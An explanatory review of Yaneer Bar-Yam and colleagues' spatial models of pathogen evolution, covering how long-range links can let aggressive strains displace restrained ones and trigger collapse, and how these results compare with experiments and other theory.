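# Yaneer Bar-Yam's models of long-range transport and catastrophic pandemic risk

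## How can a pathogen that spreads too fast destroy itself?

Yaneer Bar-Yam is an American physicist who applies statistical physics to biology and society. He earned his doctorate at MIT in 1984 and has been president of the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI), an independent research institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, since 1997. In the early 2000s, he and a few colleagues began publishing computer models of a deadly pathogen that spreads and evolves among hosts scattered over a landscape. His main collaborator was Erik Rauch, a theoretical ecologist who died in 2005, aged 31. NECSI's *Curriculum Vitae* for Bar-Yam lists one of their papers under pandemics, as an analysis of "vulnerability to global extinction from the evolution of pathogens".

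That warning rests on the simpler finding that distance can protect hosts. In the models, a strain that spreads too fast kills the hosts around it and then dies out because it has no one left to infect, while slower strains survive elsewhere. Enough long-range links can remove this protection.

If two strains differ only in how readily they infect new hosts, the faster one leaves more offspring in every generation, so natural selection should keep increasing the speed of spread. *Limited role of spatial self-structuring in emergent trade-offs during pathogen evolution* (2018), a study from outside Bar-Yam's group, explains that standard models do predict this increase, and that in a finite population it uses up the susceptible hosts and drives the pathogen extinct. A common explanation for why slower strains persist assumes a trade-off in which strains that do more harm to the host also transmit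 less. Bar-Yam's group studied the effect of geography instead, without assuming such a trade-off.

### The grid model

Rauch, Sayama and Bar-Yam (2002), in *Relationship between Measures of Fitness and Time Scale in Evolution*, placed their hosts on a square grid. Each site is empty, holds a healthy host or holds an infected host, and it touches four others, to the north, south, east and west. Time advances in steps. At every step the program updates all the sites at once, using three rules:

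- An empty site gains a healthy host with probability 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ. Here n is the number of healthy neighbours, and g, the host growth rate, is the chance per time step that a healthy host reproduces into a given empty neighbouring site.
- A healthy host becomes infected with probability 1 − (1 − τ)ᵐ. Here m is the number of infected neighbours, and τ, the transmissibility, is the chance per time step that an infected host infects a given healthy neighbour.
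- An infected host dies with probability v, the virulence, and leaves its site empty.

The first two formulas assume that each infected neighbour independently fails to pass on the disease with probability 1 − τ, so the chance that all m of them fail is (1 − τ)ᵐ. With two infected neighbours and τ = 0.3, that is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which leaves a 0.51 chance of infection. Doubling the transmissibility to τ = 0.6 raises this chance to 0.84, which is less than double, because a person whom both neighbours would infect is still infected only once.

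Hosts come back much more slowly than they disappear. With g = 0.05, an empty site between two healthy hosts has just under a one-in-ten chance of refilling at each step, so an area that a strain has emptied of hosts stays empty for some time.

Rand, Keeling and Wilson compared a grid model of this kind with its well-mixed version in 1995, before Bar-Yam's group used the approach. In 2000, Haraguchi and Sasaki showed that transmissibility on such a grid evolves to a stable value below the level at which the pathogen wipes out its hosts. The 2002 paper by Bar-Yam's group added a measurement of how a strain's success changes over time.

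### The same rules without geography

In a well-mixed population, any individual is equally likely to meet any other, so location does not matter. Physicists call the mathematical treatment of this case the mean-field approximation. In *Mean Field Approximation To a Spatial Host-Pathogen Model*, de Aguiar, Rauch and Bar-Yam (2003) derived the equations for the rules above. A simplified version, valid for low rates of infection and birth, shows why the fastest-spreading strain outcompetes the others.

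If x is the share of sites that hold healthy hosts, an infected host with four neighbours causes about 4τx new infections per time step and dies with probability v. The number of infected hosts holds steady when x = v/(4τ). With v = 0.2 and τ = 0.3, healthy hosts settle at about 17% of sites. If a mutant with τ = 0.6 then appears, each host it infects causes about 0.4 new infections per step and dies with probability 0.2, so the mutant multiplies until healthy hosts fall to about 8% of sites. At that density, a host infected with the older strain causes only about 0.1 new infections per step, and that strain dies out. A mutant that spreads even faster can then displace this one in the same way.

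De Aguiar and colleagues found that earlier equations had overcounted infections. With the corrected equations, two strains can coexist if their transmissibilities are close enough, but a clearly more transmissible strain still takes over. Differential equations can also understate the damage, since they allow a population to shrink to a minute fraction and recover, whereas a simulation counts whole hosts. Rauch and Bar-Yam (2006), in *Long-range interactions and evolutionary stability in a predator-prey system*, reported that in well-mixed simulations with evolving transmissibility, the pathogen dies out at most parameter settings, after severely depleting its hosts and sometimes killing them all.

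### Letting transmissibility evolve

To see what happens on the grid, Rauch and colleagues let the pathogen's transmissibility, τ, mutate. In their main runs, on a grid of 175 by 175 sites, each new infection had a 15% chance of having a τ 0.005 higher or lower than its parent's. They kept g and v fixed. Rauch and Bar-Yam later explained that if these could evolve too, g would grow without limit and v would shrink towards zero, because under the model's rules fast breeding has no disadvantage for the host and long infections have none for the pathogen.

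*Dynamics and Genealogy of Strains in Spatially Extended Host–Pathogen Models* (Rauch, Sayama and Bar-Yam, 2003) found that transmissibility settled below its maximum, near 0.3 with v = 0.5 and g = 0.05, and near 0.57 with v = 0.5 and g = 0.1. It reached 0.3 within 7,000 generations whether the population started at 0.15 or 0.49. *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback in Host-Pathogen Spatial Dynamics* (Stacey, Gros and Bar-Yam, 2018) reported an average of about 0.33 with g = 0.1 and v = 0.2. When the population was mixed, transmissibility climbed towards 1.

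The 2002 and 2003 papers report the same stable value, 0.3, for the same g, even though they use different values of v. As a rough check, the rules imply that an infected host that keeps exposing one healthy neighbour until the host dies will infect that neighbour with probability τ/(τ + v − τv). The values for the four reported runs follow.

| Run | g | v | Stable τ | Chance of infecting a given neighbour before death |
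|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauch and colleagues, 2002 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Rauch and colleagues, 2003 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Rauch and colleagues, 2002 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Stacey and colleagues, 2018 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

Three of the runs agree closely and the first does not, so the value of v given for that run in the 2002 paper is probably a misprint. The qualitative result does not depend on this value.

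The population stays at the stable value even though aggressive strains, those with high transmissibility, keep arising and do well at first. In the 2003 runs, a new mutant at the stable value of τ = 0.3 infected one other host on average, while a new mutant at τ = 1 infected 1.4. The aggressive mutant is therefore fitter by the usual measure, the number of offspring per individual. But when the researchers averaged offspring over all infected hosts and many generations, including each mutant's late descendants, the average was highest at τ = 0.3.

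To find out when the advantage disappears, Rauch and colleagues counted a mutant's expected descendants after each generation. Very aggressive mutants are rare when τ changes in small steps, so for these runs they let mutation set τ to a random value between 0.2 and 1. Strains above the stable value grew quickly, peaked and began to decline after about 30 generations on average, but their early lead was so large that they fell behind the stable type only after roughly 200. A biologist who watched this population for 100 generations would wrongly conclude that selection favours the most transmissible strains in the long run.

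Stacey and colleagues ran a more controlled version of the test, without mutation. They filled the grid with a strain at τ = 0.33, introduced a rival at τ = 0.45, and measured the chance that the rival's line was still alive at each generation, rather than counting its descendants. The rival's line was more likely than a native line to survive the first few dozen generations, but less likely to survive beyond about 74, and none of the 10,000 invasions succeeded.

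### Why early success turns into failure

A new, faster-spreading mutant starts with plenty of healthy hosts nearby because its slower-spreading ancestors left them uninfected. It then infects them faster than the host population can regrow. In the 2003 simulations, the number of healthy hosts next to a mutant strain fell within about 40 generations from the level typical of the parent strain to a lower level typical of the mutant. The mutant's descendants inherit its high transmissibility but have fewer healthy hosts nearby. Stacey and colleagues call this effect "descendant-shading", by analogy with a tree that shades its own seedlings.

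In a well-mixed population, a strain that spreads too fast is at no disadvantage relative to the others, because all strains draw on the same hosts and suffer equally when hosts run low. On the grid, it mainly depletes the hosts near itself. Infection passes only between neighbours, so nearby infections are mostly related, and strains form clusters even though the model has no rule for clustering. Rauch and colleagues confirmed this by recording the ancestry of every infection. They found that the further apart two infected hosts were, the further back their last common ancestor lay. They also found that a strain sharing the grid with many others had about as many healthy hosts beside it as it would have had alone. Aggressive strains typically lasted around 200 generations, which was too short to cross the whole grid, so they died out locally, and hosts and slower strains moved back into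 the empty area.

De Aguiar and colleagues estimated how small a patch of hosts must be for this to happen. They used equations that track pairs of neighbouring sites, with g = 0.05 and v = 0.2, and gave each mutant a transmissibility 0.05 above that of the resident strain. When the mutant arrives, infections surge, hosts crash and the number of infected hosts falls almost to zero before recovering. In a small patch, that low point is less than one host, so the strain dies out. At τ = 0.2, the resident needs about 100 sites to survive the crash and the mutant only 45, so the mutant tends to take over. At τ = 0.7, the resident needs about 780 sites and the mutant 890, so in patches between those sizes the mutant dies out and the resident survives. The calculation treats each patch as isolated and does not predict the value of 0.3, but it shows why spreading faster should stop being an advantage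 somewhere below the maximum.

There is more direct evidence that location is what defeats the aggressive strains. Stacey and colleagues repeated their invasion test while swapping isolated infected hosts between places that had the same mix of healthy and empty neighbours. The swap leaves the overall numbers and the immediate surroundings unchanged and only moves a strain away from the wider area that its ancestors had stripped. With swapping, 1,425 of 10,000 invasions by the faster strain succeeded, where none had before. (Biologists disagree about whether to describe such restraint as group selection; Goodnight, Rauch and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution in spatial predator-prey models and the "prudent predator"*, argue that neither that idea nor kin selection captures it.)

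### What the model leaves out

Every infection in the model ends in death, with no recovery or immunity, so Rauch and colleagues restricted the model's relevance to diseases that are at least usually fatal. Hosts do not avoid the sick, isolate themselves or flee, and healthy hosts never die of other causes. The group reports that the general pattern survived when they added deaths among healthy hosts, limited local movement, occasional long-distance dispersal of hosts and other grid layouts, but they do not list recovery among these changes.

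A fast strain can also run out of victims if infection leaves people immune instead of dead. Stacey and colleagues point out that if g is zero, the rules are equivalent to the standard epidemic model in which people recover and stay immune, since an immune host blocks the disease just as an empty site does. But people survive infection in the standard model, and that makes a great difference to any forecast of catastrophe.

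The model also has no built-in link between transmissibility and virulence. All strains share the same v, so a more transmissible strain kills more hosts only because it infects more of them. Stacey and colleagues regard this as a strength because trade-offs inside the host are hard to measure in living populations, and their simulations show that transmissibility can stop rising without one. The simulations establish only that this is possible. A real pathogen may face both kinds of limit, and the simulations can't determine which applies to a given disease.

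The model also assumes that hosts regrow quickly, which fits human disease poorly. With g = 0.05 and v = 0.2, an infection lasts five time steps on average, and a single healthy host takes about twenty to fill a given empty site next to it. Hosts can therefore replace their dead within a few infection lifetimes. Human populations take decades to do so, while most acute infections last days or weeks.

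## What happens when long-range links are added?

On the plain grid, an aggressive strain dies out because it cannot leave the area it has emptied of hosts. Real diseases often can escape, because wind carries spores, and people carry seeds, animals and infections across oceans. Rauch and Bar-Yam asked how many long-range links they could add to the host-pathogen model before local extinction no longer keeps aggressive strains in check.

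Earlier research on networks gave reason to expect that a very small share of long-range links would remove the protection of distance. In 1998, Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz introduced the "small-world" network, a regular grid or ring in which some links lead to random distant points. Even a tiny share of such links greatly shortens the average route between two points. If it also removed the protection of distance, the grid model would have little bearing on real populations, since most of them have some long-range movement.

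An earlier disease model suggested that the share could be larger. In *Small world effect in an epidemiological model*, Abramson and Kuperman simulated up to a million people on a ring, most often with each person linked to the six nearest. People who caught the disease recovered, stayed immune for a while and then became susceptible again. With few long-range links, the disease persisted at a low, irregular level. Regular waves across the whole population appeared only when about 40% of the links had been rewired to random places. The average route between people had become short at a much lower share, so Abramson and Kuperman suspected that the waves depended on tightly knit neighbourhoods breaking up. Their pathogen did not evolve, and the links changed the pattern of outbreaks without wiping anything out.

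### Rewired links and random jumps

Rauch and Bar-Yam kept the rules of the grid model, in which transmissibility (τ) can mutate while the host growth rate (g) and virulence (v) stay fixed. They then added long-range links in two ways.

One way to add long-range links is to turn the grid into a small-world network. The program rewires each link between neighbouring sites to a random site with probability p. At p = 0 the network is the plain grid, and at p = 1 every link is random. After the rewiring, the network stays the same for the whole run. Both the disease and the hosts can spread along the long-range links, so a healthy host can reproduce into an empty site far away.

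The other version leaves the grid intact and lets only the pathogen travel long distances, while hosts still reproduce only into neighbouring sites. Here p is the probability that an infected host gets a chance to infect a site picked at random from the whole grid, with a new site picked each time. If that site holds a healthy host, infection succeeds with probability τ. Rauch and Bar-Yam considered this version more realistic for cases such as airborne pathogens.

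### The threshold

They measured whether host and pathogen both survived for 100,000 generations. The exact cut-off matters little because populations in the model either die out within a time at most proportional to the system's size or last for a time that grows exponentially with it. Few runs therefore fall in between.

Rauch and Bar-Yam simulated the small-world network on a grid of 250 by 250 sites, with 11 runs at each value of p. As p rose, the probability of coexistence stayed high and then dropped sharply. They defined the critical density, p_c, as the value of p above which host and pathogen coexist in fewer than half of the runs. With so few runs, the thresholds are approximate, but they differ so much between settings that this hardly affects the comparison.

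| v | g | p_c with rewired links | p_c with random jumps by the pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | stable at every p | stable at every p |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | stable at every p |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The published table gives the middle value of g as 0.01, which is probably a misprint for 0.1. A figure caption in the same paper lists the values as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the thresholds in that column lie between those for 0.05 and 0.2.

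Hosts that regrow quickly can withstand far more long-range links. By the paper's formula, a grid with sides of L sites has 4pL² of these links. With v = 0.2 on the 250 by 250 grid, the threshold is about 250 links at g = 0.05 and about 112,500 at g = 0.2. (The formula counts four links per site, so both numbers halve if a link shared by two sites is counted only once.) Higher virulence lowers the threshold. At g = 0.05, raising v from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts p_c by a factor of 200.

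The thresholds for random jumps look higher, mostly by a factor of between 3 and 10, but p measures different things in the two versions. With rewiring, p is the share of links that are long-range, and because each site starts with four links, an infected host has 4p long-range links on average. With random jumps, p is the chance of a single long-range attempt. If that chance comes once per time step, the thresholds at v = 0.2 and g = 0.05 are 0.004 and 0.005 long-range attempts per infected host per step. Where both versions have a threshold, the converted figures differ by at most a factor of 2.5. The conversion may also explain why random jumps never destabilise the population at v = 0.2 and g = 0.2, since collapse there takes about 1.8 long-range attempts per step with rewiring, and random jumps supply at most one.

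So in the simulations, a few long-range links do not always remove the protection of distance. In some settings, host and pathogen can coexist even with many such links, but adding more can still end that coexistence. With v = 0.2 and g = 0.2, they usually coexist when 40% of the links are long-range and usually fail to when 50% are. An observer who had seen the population survive every increase up to 40% would have no reason, from survival alone, to expect a different result from the next one.

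The table also shows why the model can't be used to estimate how close any real population is to such a threshold. Within a fourfold range of g and a fourfold range of v, p_c runs from one link in 10,000 to no threshold at all, and Rauch and Bar-Yam did not fit g, v or p to an actual disease. They also do not report how p_c changes with the size of the grid, so it is unclear whether the share of long-range links or their total number would matter in a much larger population. In *Transition to extinction*, an essay for a general audience, Bar-Yam (2016) writes "We don't know" about how close the world is to the tipping point.

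### How links rescue aggressive strains

The pathogen settles at a higher transmissibility as p rises. A long-range link can carry an aggressive strain to fresh hosts before it has used up those around it. When links are rare, few aggressive strains spread through one in time, and slower strains still refill the areas that aggressive ones leave empty. Above p_c, aggressive strains reach new areas often enough to replace the slower ones everywhere, so no sustainable strain remains to take over when they crash.

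With long-range links, the population behaves much like a well-mixed one, in which each faster strain can displace the last. In *Invasion and Extinction in the Mean Field Approximation for a Spatial Host-Pathogen Model*, De Aguiar, Rauch and Bar-Yam (2004) calculated that with g = 0.05, v = 0.2 and a resident strain at τ = 0.4, a mutant's τ must exceed the resident's by more than about 0.025 for the mutant to replace it.

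The size of the host patches largely determines how many links the population can withstand. Rauch and Bar-Yam measured the average area of a connected patch of hosts containing a pathogen before adding any long-range links, and compared it with p_c across their parameter settings. They found that p_c was roughly proportional to the area to the power −1.5 (r² = 0.94), so it falls to about a third when the area doubles and to about a thirtieth when the area grows tenfold. By this rule, the 450-fold gap between the thresholds for g = 0.05 and g = 0.2 at v = 0.2 corresponds to patches that differ about sixtyfold in area.

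A larger patch contains more long-range links. At p = 0.001 there is about one for every 250 sites, so a strain that spreads through 50 sites will probably encounter none, while one that spreads through 1,000 will encounter about four. This alone would make p_c fall only in proportion to the area. Time may explain the steeper fall. Rauch and Bar-Yam point out that a strain that thrives for many generations before running out of hosts has more opportunities to use its links.

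They also expressed the threshold as a distance. On a small-world network, shortcuts barely shorten routes between nearby sites, but beyond a crossover distance they make routes much shorter than on the plain grid. This distance shrinks as p rises. At the threshold, the crossover distance was about 2.1 times the average patch diameter (r² = 0.97), so the population remains stable as long as the area that still works like a plain grid is comfortably wider than a typical patch.

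Host and pathogen can fail to coexist on a plain grid for a similar reason if it is too small. An aggressive strain takes time to exhaust its hosts, and on a small grid it can replace every other strain before that happens. Rauch and Bar-Yam found that host and pathogen coexisted only above a minimum grid size, which was larger when hosts regrew slowly. The minimum side length was about 30 sites plus a tenth of an aggressive strain's total population over its whole existence. If that total is 1,000, the grid needs sides of about 130 sites. (The paper's text describes the minimum area as proportional to this total, but its fitted line is for the side length.) Adding long-range links has much the same effect as shrinking the grid, because both leave fewer places that an outbreak cannot reach quickly.

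Patch size depends on the pathogen. In *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics*, Stacey (2015) held transmissibility (τ) fixed on a plain grid with g = 0.1 and v = 0.2 and measured the distance over which hosts cluster. His fitted curve gives about 3 sites at τ = 0.33, close to where evolution settles, and about 8 at τ = 0.45. He argues that a mutant with the higher value fails because it needs larger patches of hosts to sustain itself than the resident strain leaves.

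This result may explain why the collapse is so sharp. Long-range links raise transmissibility, higher transmissibility enlarges the patches, and a population with larger patches tolerates fewer links, so each step could make the next one easier. But Stacey's measurements come from a grid without long-range links, so this feedback remains a conjecture.

### Testing the role of distance

Adding long-range links changes several things at once, including how easily hosts recolonise empty land. Stacey and colleagues isolated the effect on competition between strains in invasion tests using g = 0.1 and v = 0.2. Swapping infected hosts between places let the aggressive strain win 1,425 of 10,000 trials, compared with none without swapping.

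Stacey and colleagues then had the program make only some of the possible swaps. With 2,000 trials at each level, the aggressive strain's success became detectable when the program made about a quarter of the swaps, and it stopped increasing at about nine-tenths. Rauch and Bar-Yam found a lower threshold, 2% of links, for the same g and v, but their experiment ran for 100,000 generations in which new mutants kept arising. Over that many generations, a success rate too low to show up in 2,000 trials can still decide the outcome.

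In another test, Stacey and colleagues replaced the grid with a random network. Each site still had four fixed neighbours, but they could be anywhere, so any site was only a few steps from any other. The aggressive strain took over in 2,233 of 10,000 trials. Even a favoured strain can die out by chance while it is rare, so it is unsurprising that most attempts failed.

Swapping made no measurable difference on the random network. The success rates with and without it differed by 0.004, with a margin of error of 0.01. This is expected because no place on a random network is far from any other. The result also shows that a fixed set of neighbours is not enough to protect the slower strain, which needs parts of the population to be many steps apart. Infected hosts on the random network still had infected neighbours more often than in a well-mixed population, yet the aggressive strain could win.

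Random links also make it easier for a pathogen to keep spreading at all. Stacey and colleagues examined a case in which infected hosts die after one time step and no new hosts appear. The pathogen can keep spreading on the grid only if τ is above 0.5, while on the random network the limit is about a third. Long-range links can therefore help slower strains too, although aggressive strains have the advantage when they compete.

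### What dies out

Rauch and Bar-Yam call the collapse "global extinction", but their simulations measure the end of coexistence between pathogen and hosts. A run counts as a failure if the pathogen disappears, whether or not the hosts survive. The pathogen is always lost in a collapse because it cannot outlive its hosts. Rauch and Bar-Yam report that the hosts are severely depleted and, in some cases, go extinct, but they do not say how often each occurs.

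Healthy hosts in the model never die of other causes, so if even a few escape infection, they will repopulate the grid once the pathogen has gone. Such a run counts as the same failure as one that leaves the grid empty, even though the hosts survive. The critical density is therefore the threshold at which the pathogen dies out after killing many hosts. The level of mixing at which the hosts themselves usually die out could be higher, if there is one.

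Bar-Yam's 2016 essay goes further than these results. It says that at the critical point pathogens become so aggressive that "the entire host population dies", and the pathogens die with it. The 2006 paper supports the claim that this sometimes happens, but does not show that it happens in every collapse, or even in most.

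## Do experiments and other models agree that mixing favours aggressive pathogens?

The biologists Mike Boots and Akira Sasaki linked long-distance infection to deadlier disease in *'Small worlds' and the evolution of virulence* (1999), seven years before Rauch and Bar-Yam published their threshold. They asked why diseases carried by insects or water, such as malaria and cholera, tend to be more virulent than those that spread by direct contact. Their model also placed hosts on a grid and let them reproduce only into neighbouring sites, but a chosen share of infections could land anywhere. Virulence could evolve, and deadlier strains transmitted more. As the share of distant infections grew, virulence rose gradually at first, then faster beyond what they called a "critical connectivity". They suggested that human diseases might become more virulent as the world grew more connected.

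Rauch and Bar-Yam make a stronger claim than Boots and Sasaki, whose critical connectivity is a bend in a curve. Above Rauch and Bar-Yam's 2006 threshold, host and pathogen usually fail to coexist. Other research gives much more support to the idea that mixing raises virulence than to this collapse. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a 2015 review, reports a broad consensus among theorists that virulence evolves to lower levels where movement is restricted and to higher levels where populations are well connected.

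### Laboratory tests

Kerr and colleagues (2006) tested the idea with *E. coli* bacteria and T4, a virus that multiplies inside a bacterium and then bursts it. They kept many small populations in the wells of a laboratory plate and regularly transferred samples between wells. Lion and Gandon (2015) explain in *Evolution of spatially structured host–parasite interactions* that samples went to neighbouring wells in one treatment and to random wells in the other, with the same probability of transfer. Local transfers favoured "prudent" viruses, while random transfers favoured "rapacious" ones. The rapacious viruses won when both types competed for the same bacteria but produced fewer offspring when alone. Eshelman and colleagues (2010) traced the rapacious strategy to mutations in a single viral gene, rI. The mutants killed their hosts faster and were more common under unrestricted migration.

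Neither study could reveal a sharp threshold, because the researchers compared restricted with unrestricted migration instead of increasing migration in small steps. Unrestricted migration did not inevitably end in collapse. The rapacious viruses used up their bacteria faster, but enough viruses survived for the researchers to isolate and study.

According to Lion and Gandon, the T4 design is limited because the experimenters moved the samples themselves and did not change how far the hosts could travel. Boots and Mealor (2007) did vary host movement, using moth larvae that live inside their food. Stiffer food reduced how far the larvae, and the virus they carried, could move. Yong (2008), in *Viruses evolve to be more infectious in well-connected populations*, reports that after 40 weeks and eight moth generations, viruses from the hard food were three times less infective than those from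 the soft food. Infectivity was highest at an intermediate stiffness, although Lion and Gandon note that this peak was not statistically significant. Boots and Mealor measured only infectivity, so their result bears on transmissibility but does not show whether virulence changed. They compared too few levels of stiffness to locate a threshold.

In another experiment, the viruses that killed faster spread less well between hosts. Leggett, Wild and colleagues (2017), in *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, used strains of a bacterial virus that took either about 29 or about 37 minutes to kill a cell. The fast killers competed better inside a shared host. Over roughly 20 viral generations, the researchers varied how scarce the hosts were and whether each well started with one strain or two. Where hosts were scarce, as they tend to be when infection is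 local, killing times fell to about 28 minutes with either one strain or two. Where hosts were more plentiful and each well held a single strain, killing took about 31 minutes.

Leggett and colleagues acknowledge that their design partly produced this outcome, because they started with strains in which fast killing and poor transmission already went together. They also did not vary migration. But the experiment shows why a strain that is aggressive in Bar-Yam's sense, meaning that it transmits readily, need not be the deadlier one.

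More recent experiments have mostly measured other traits. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of massive, parallel bacteriophage outbreaks in compost communities* (2026), a virus in closed compost communities showed no detectable evolution over 40 weeks, despite massive outbreaks. When migration connected the communities, new genotypes arose and replaced the old ones. *Coevolutionary training of phages can be more successful* (2025) found that viruses could evolve to infect a wider range of bacteria in several small habitats than in one large one. In an earlier experiment, *Differential impact of simultaneous migration on coevolving hosts and parasites*, host range widened with migration but levelled off at a migration rate of about 1%. Infecting more kinds of bacteria is different from infecting a given host more readily, so the results on host range neither support nor contradict Bar-Yam's model.

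### A trade-off that stops the runaway

Bar-Yam's models put no limit on transmissibility inside the host, whereas most other theorists assume that a pathogen that multiplies faster transmits more but also kills its host sooner. Wild, Gardner and West used this trade-off in *Adaptation and the evolution of parasite virulence in a connected world* (2009) to work out why dispersal affects virulence. In their model, hosts live in patches of a few individuals each, and a fraction of new infections lands in other patches. Virulence, z, is the extra death rate that infection causes, and it evolves.

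Their main numerical example sets the natural death rate at 1 and the transmission rate at 5z/(1 + z), which rises with virulence (z) but levels off. An infection lasts 1/(1 + z) on average, so in a well-mixed population a strain's total transmission is proportional to 5z/(1 + z)². This peaks at 1.25 when z = 1. At z = 2 the pathogen transmits a third faster, but its host survives only two-thirds as long, and the total falls to 1.11. Selection therefore doesn't push virulence above 1, even when every infection disperses. With less dispersal, virulence settles lower, though in the published examples it stays above about 0.7.

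As in Bar-Yam's models, mixing favours more aggressive strains, but here virulence does not keep rising until extinction. That limit depends on the shape of the trade-off between transmission and virulence. If transmission rose linearly with virulence, as 5z, total transmission would be 5z/(1 + z), which keeps growing however deadly the strain becomes. Lion and Gandon confirm that non-spatial theory predicts maximal virulence in this case, and that local competition for hosts can still hold it at an intermediate level. Whether virulence would keep rising in a well-mixed population therefore depends partly on biology inside the host, and researchers assess the evidence on that differently. Lion and Boots (2010), in *Are parasites "prudent" in space?*, wrote that empirical support for such trade-offs was increasing, while *Limited role of spatial self-structuring in emergent trade-offs during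 pathogen evolution* (2018) describes the evidence as scarce.

The analysis by Wild and colleagues assumes infinitely many patches and a steady state in which the pathogen persists. Under these assumptions the pathogen cannot die out everywhere by chance, so the analysis could not have shown a collapse like the one in Rauch and Bar-Yam's model.

### The dispute over group selection

Wild and colleagues argued that inclusive fitness theory, which counts an individual's effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, fully explains the results of the T4 and moth experiments. They were responding to biologists who had cited those experiments as evidence that pathogens evolve restraint for the good of the group.

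In their model, dispersal favours virulence for three reasons. Offspring that leave are worth more because they can reach patches with fewer competitors. Offspring that leave also do not compete with their parent for hosts, and they do not compete with the parent's other relatives. The last effect depends on relatedness, r, the chance that two pathogens in the same patch share a recent ancestor. If d is the share of infections that disperse and I is the average number of infected hosts per patch, then r = (1 − d)/(1 − d + dI). With two infected hosts per patch, r falls from 1 when no infections disperse to one-third when half of them do, and to zero when all do. (A deadlier strain also removes competitors by killing its own host, which helps its relatives most when dispersal is low, but this effect was too small to reverse the result.)

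Wade, Wilson, Bar-Yam and 15 colleagues responded in *Nature* with *Multilevel and kin selection in a connected world* (2010). They rearranged the same equation to separate selection within patches, which favoured higher virulence, from selection among patches, which favoured lower virulence. In their view, restraint therefore evolved through group selection. They argued that choosing the inclusive fitness description over this one was "a research preference and not a scientific result".

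Wild and colleagues answered that their critics had confused selection with adaptation. Selection can act at several levels at once, but they held that a group, unlike an individual, evolves as if designed to maximise its fitness only when competition within it is negligible. The critics' own calculation showed strong selection within patches.

This part of the dispute does not affect whether air travel would favour aggressive strains. Both sides accepted that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. The descriptions divide the same total effect of selection into different components, so a biologist from either side would predict that virulence rises with dispersal in this model.

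Wade and colleagues also argued in the response that neither theory, in its usual steady-state form, captures strains that succeed at first and destroy themselves many generations later, an omission that could change a prediction. Rauch and colleagues had measured this delayed failure on the grid. Averaging over local conditions misses it because the damage builds up across a whole region.

Lion and Boots found that this objection holds in some cases. They calculated the direction of selection from pairs of neighbouring sites, much as de Aguiar and colleagues had done. Without a trade-off, the calculation predicted that transmissibility would rise to its maximum. Simulations on a random network agreed, but on a square grid transmissibility settled at a finite value. They attributed the difference to local extinction, in which fast strains wiped out whole clusters of hosts, because a calculation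 based on pairs cannot represent this. When they added a trade-off, the calculation matched the simulations well except on the grid at very low dispersal. They explained the match by arguing that the trade-off keeps transmissibility below the level at which large-scale self-destruction matters. Bar-Yam's mechanism therefore operates in his own model, but it may matter little for a pathogen whose transmission is already limited by processes inside the host.

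### When more mixing does not mean more harm

Even with a trade-off, the effect of mixing depends on what happens to hosts after infection. Lion and Boots compared three life cycles. In the first, hosts can catch the disease again immediately after recovering, and the population stays constant. Local infection slowed the pathogen's evolution but did not change how heavily it ended up exploiting its hosts. In the second, recovered hosts are immune for a time. The pathogen then evolved to exploit its hosts less when infection was local, and exploitation rose steadily with mixing until it reached the level found in a well-mixed population.

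The third life cycle is closest to Bar-Yam's, because infected hosts die and leave empty sites that neighbouring hosts refill. Purely local infection again favoured restraint, but virulence peaked at an intermediate level of dispersal, above its value in a well-mixed population. Long-distance infection makes neighbouring pathogens less related, so restraint helps fewer relatives. It also lets a fast-transmitting strain reach uninfected hosts elsewhere. Over a wide range of dispersal levels, these effects outweighed the advantage of restraint.

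The overshoot was modest. With the functions that Lion and Boots used, the optimal virulence in a well-mixed population is about 1.72. Lion and Gandon later simulated the same case on a grid for many combinations of host and pathogen dispersal, and average virulence ranged from about 1.1 to 1.9. The peak appeared only when hosts dispersed little, which may be why Wild and colleagues, whose hosts moved more, did not find it. So a partly connected population could face somewhat deadlier strains than a fully mixed one, and adding links beyond the peak would reduce virulence slightly.

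Lion and Boots point out that most human infections kill too few people to change population size, so the first two life cycles fit them better than the third. On that reasoning, distance restrains a human pathogen only if infection leaves lasting immunity. For diseases that don't, long-range travel may have no restraint to remove.

Wodarz, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Nearest-Neighbor Interactions, Habitat Fragmentation, and the Persistence of Host-Pathogen Systems*, simulated cases in which host and pathogen would persist in a well-mixed population. Restricting contact to nearest neighbours made extinction more likely, because the outcome then depended on events at a handful of sites, and small populations die out easily. This does not contradict Rauch and Bar-Yam, who studied a pathogen that usually dies out when well mixed, but it does show that local contact is not always safer than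 mixing.

Clustering can also allow a disease to exterminate its hosts. *Stochastic Spatial Models of Plant Diseases* explains that in a simple well-mixed model, the disease dies out before the hosts do, because infected individuals meet too few healthy ones. If the remaining hosts live in clusters, transmission can stay high even when very few are left.

### Another model with a threshold

Much of the 2018 paper supports Bar-Yam, although its title suggests a result against him. Its simulated hosts live on a grid with eight neighbours each. They recover from infection, stay immune for a fixed time and then become susceptible again. The transmission rate and the length of infection both evolve, with no built-in trade-off between them, but one emerges on a plain grid. Infections form travelling waves, and evolution settles where the product of the transmission rate, the length of infection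 and the number of neighbours is about 6.6, so strains that transmit faster have shorter infections.

This restraint broke down when hosts moved around enough, or when a small share of contacts was long-distance. The share needed was below 10% in every case the researchers tried. Above that level the waves disappeared, and transmission rate and infection length kept rising, as in a well-mixed population. Eventually every host was infected at once, and the pathogen died out. The role of spatial structure is "limited" in the sense that a little mixing removes its effect, which is close to what Rauch and Bar-Yam found in a different model. However, no hosts die in this model, and the population ends up healthy and free of the pathogen, so crossing the threshold at which restraint is lost need not lead to catastrophe.

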